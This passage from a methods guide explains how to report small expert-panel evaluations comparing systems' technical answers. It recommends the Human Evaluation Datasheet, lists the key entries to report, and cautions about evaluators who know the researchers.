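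A small study can serve as a pilot for a larger one by showing whether the instructions are clear, how long each comparison takes and whether the questions are too easy. It gives a poor estimate of how much experts differ, so anyone planning the larger study should try several values for this variation, as Card and colleagues recommend for uncertain quantities.

### What to report

Readers can judge these limits only if they know how the study worked, and papers often leave that out. Of the Likert experiments that Card and colleagues examined, 28% did not report how many workers took part and 34% did not report how many ratings each item received.

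The *Human Evaluation Datasheet* is a standard form for such details, which Shimorina and Belz (2021) introduced in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*. The latest version is Belz and Thomson (2025), *HEDS 3.0*. Researchers should ideally complete it before the study, when the design is final, and register it publicly. That also stops them from choosing the analysis after seeing the ratings. The form is long, but for a small comparison of technical answers these entries matter most:

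- how many answers from each system the evaluators judged, and how the researchers chose them
- the power analysis behind the sample size, with its method, result and code
- how many evaluators took part, whether they were experts in the subject, and how the researchers recruited, trained and paid them
- whether the researchers already knew any evaluators or took part themselves
- the exact question and definitions that evaluators saw, and every response they could give (a choice between two answers with a "no preference" option counts as three)
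- any checks on the quality of the judgements, and which evaluators or judgements the researchers excluded
- how the researchers turned the responses into scores, including what they did with ties
- the method for estimating the size and significance of the difference
- agreement between evaluators, and each evaluator's agreement with their own earlier judgements, with the statistic used for each.

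Evaluators' prior acquaintance with the researchers usually gets too little attention. Small panels often consist of colleagues, who may know which system the researchers built or share their idea of a good answer. Standard errors do not account for this. As Homan and colleagues point out, a significance test addresses chance variation in sampling and does not correct for an unrepresentative sample.

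The datasheet has no separate entry for which evaluators judged which answers, so researchers should add one. "Three experts each judged all eight questions" is enough for a crossed design. Researchers should also state whether their conclusion is about these evaluators or a larger group. If it is about a larger group, they should name that group and show whether the conclusion still holds when each evaluator is left out in turn.

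Card and colleagues also ask researchers to share their anonymised ratings. For a study the size of the worked example, this takes one table of 48 numbers. Readers who disagree with the choice of test, the treatment of ties or the weight given to Expert 3 can then redo the analysis their own way.
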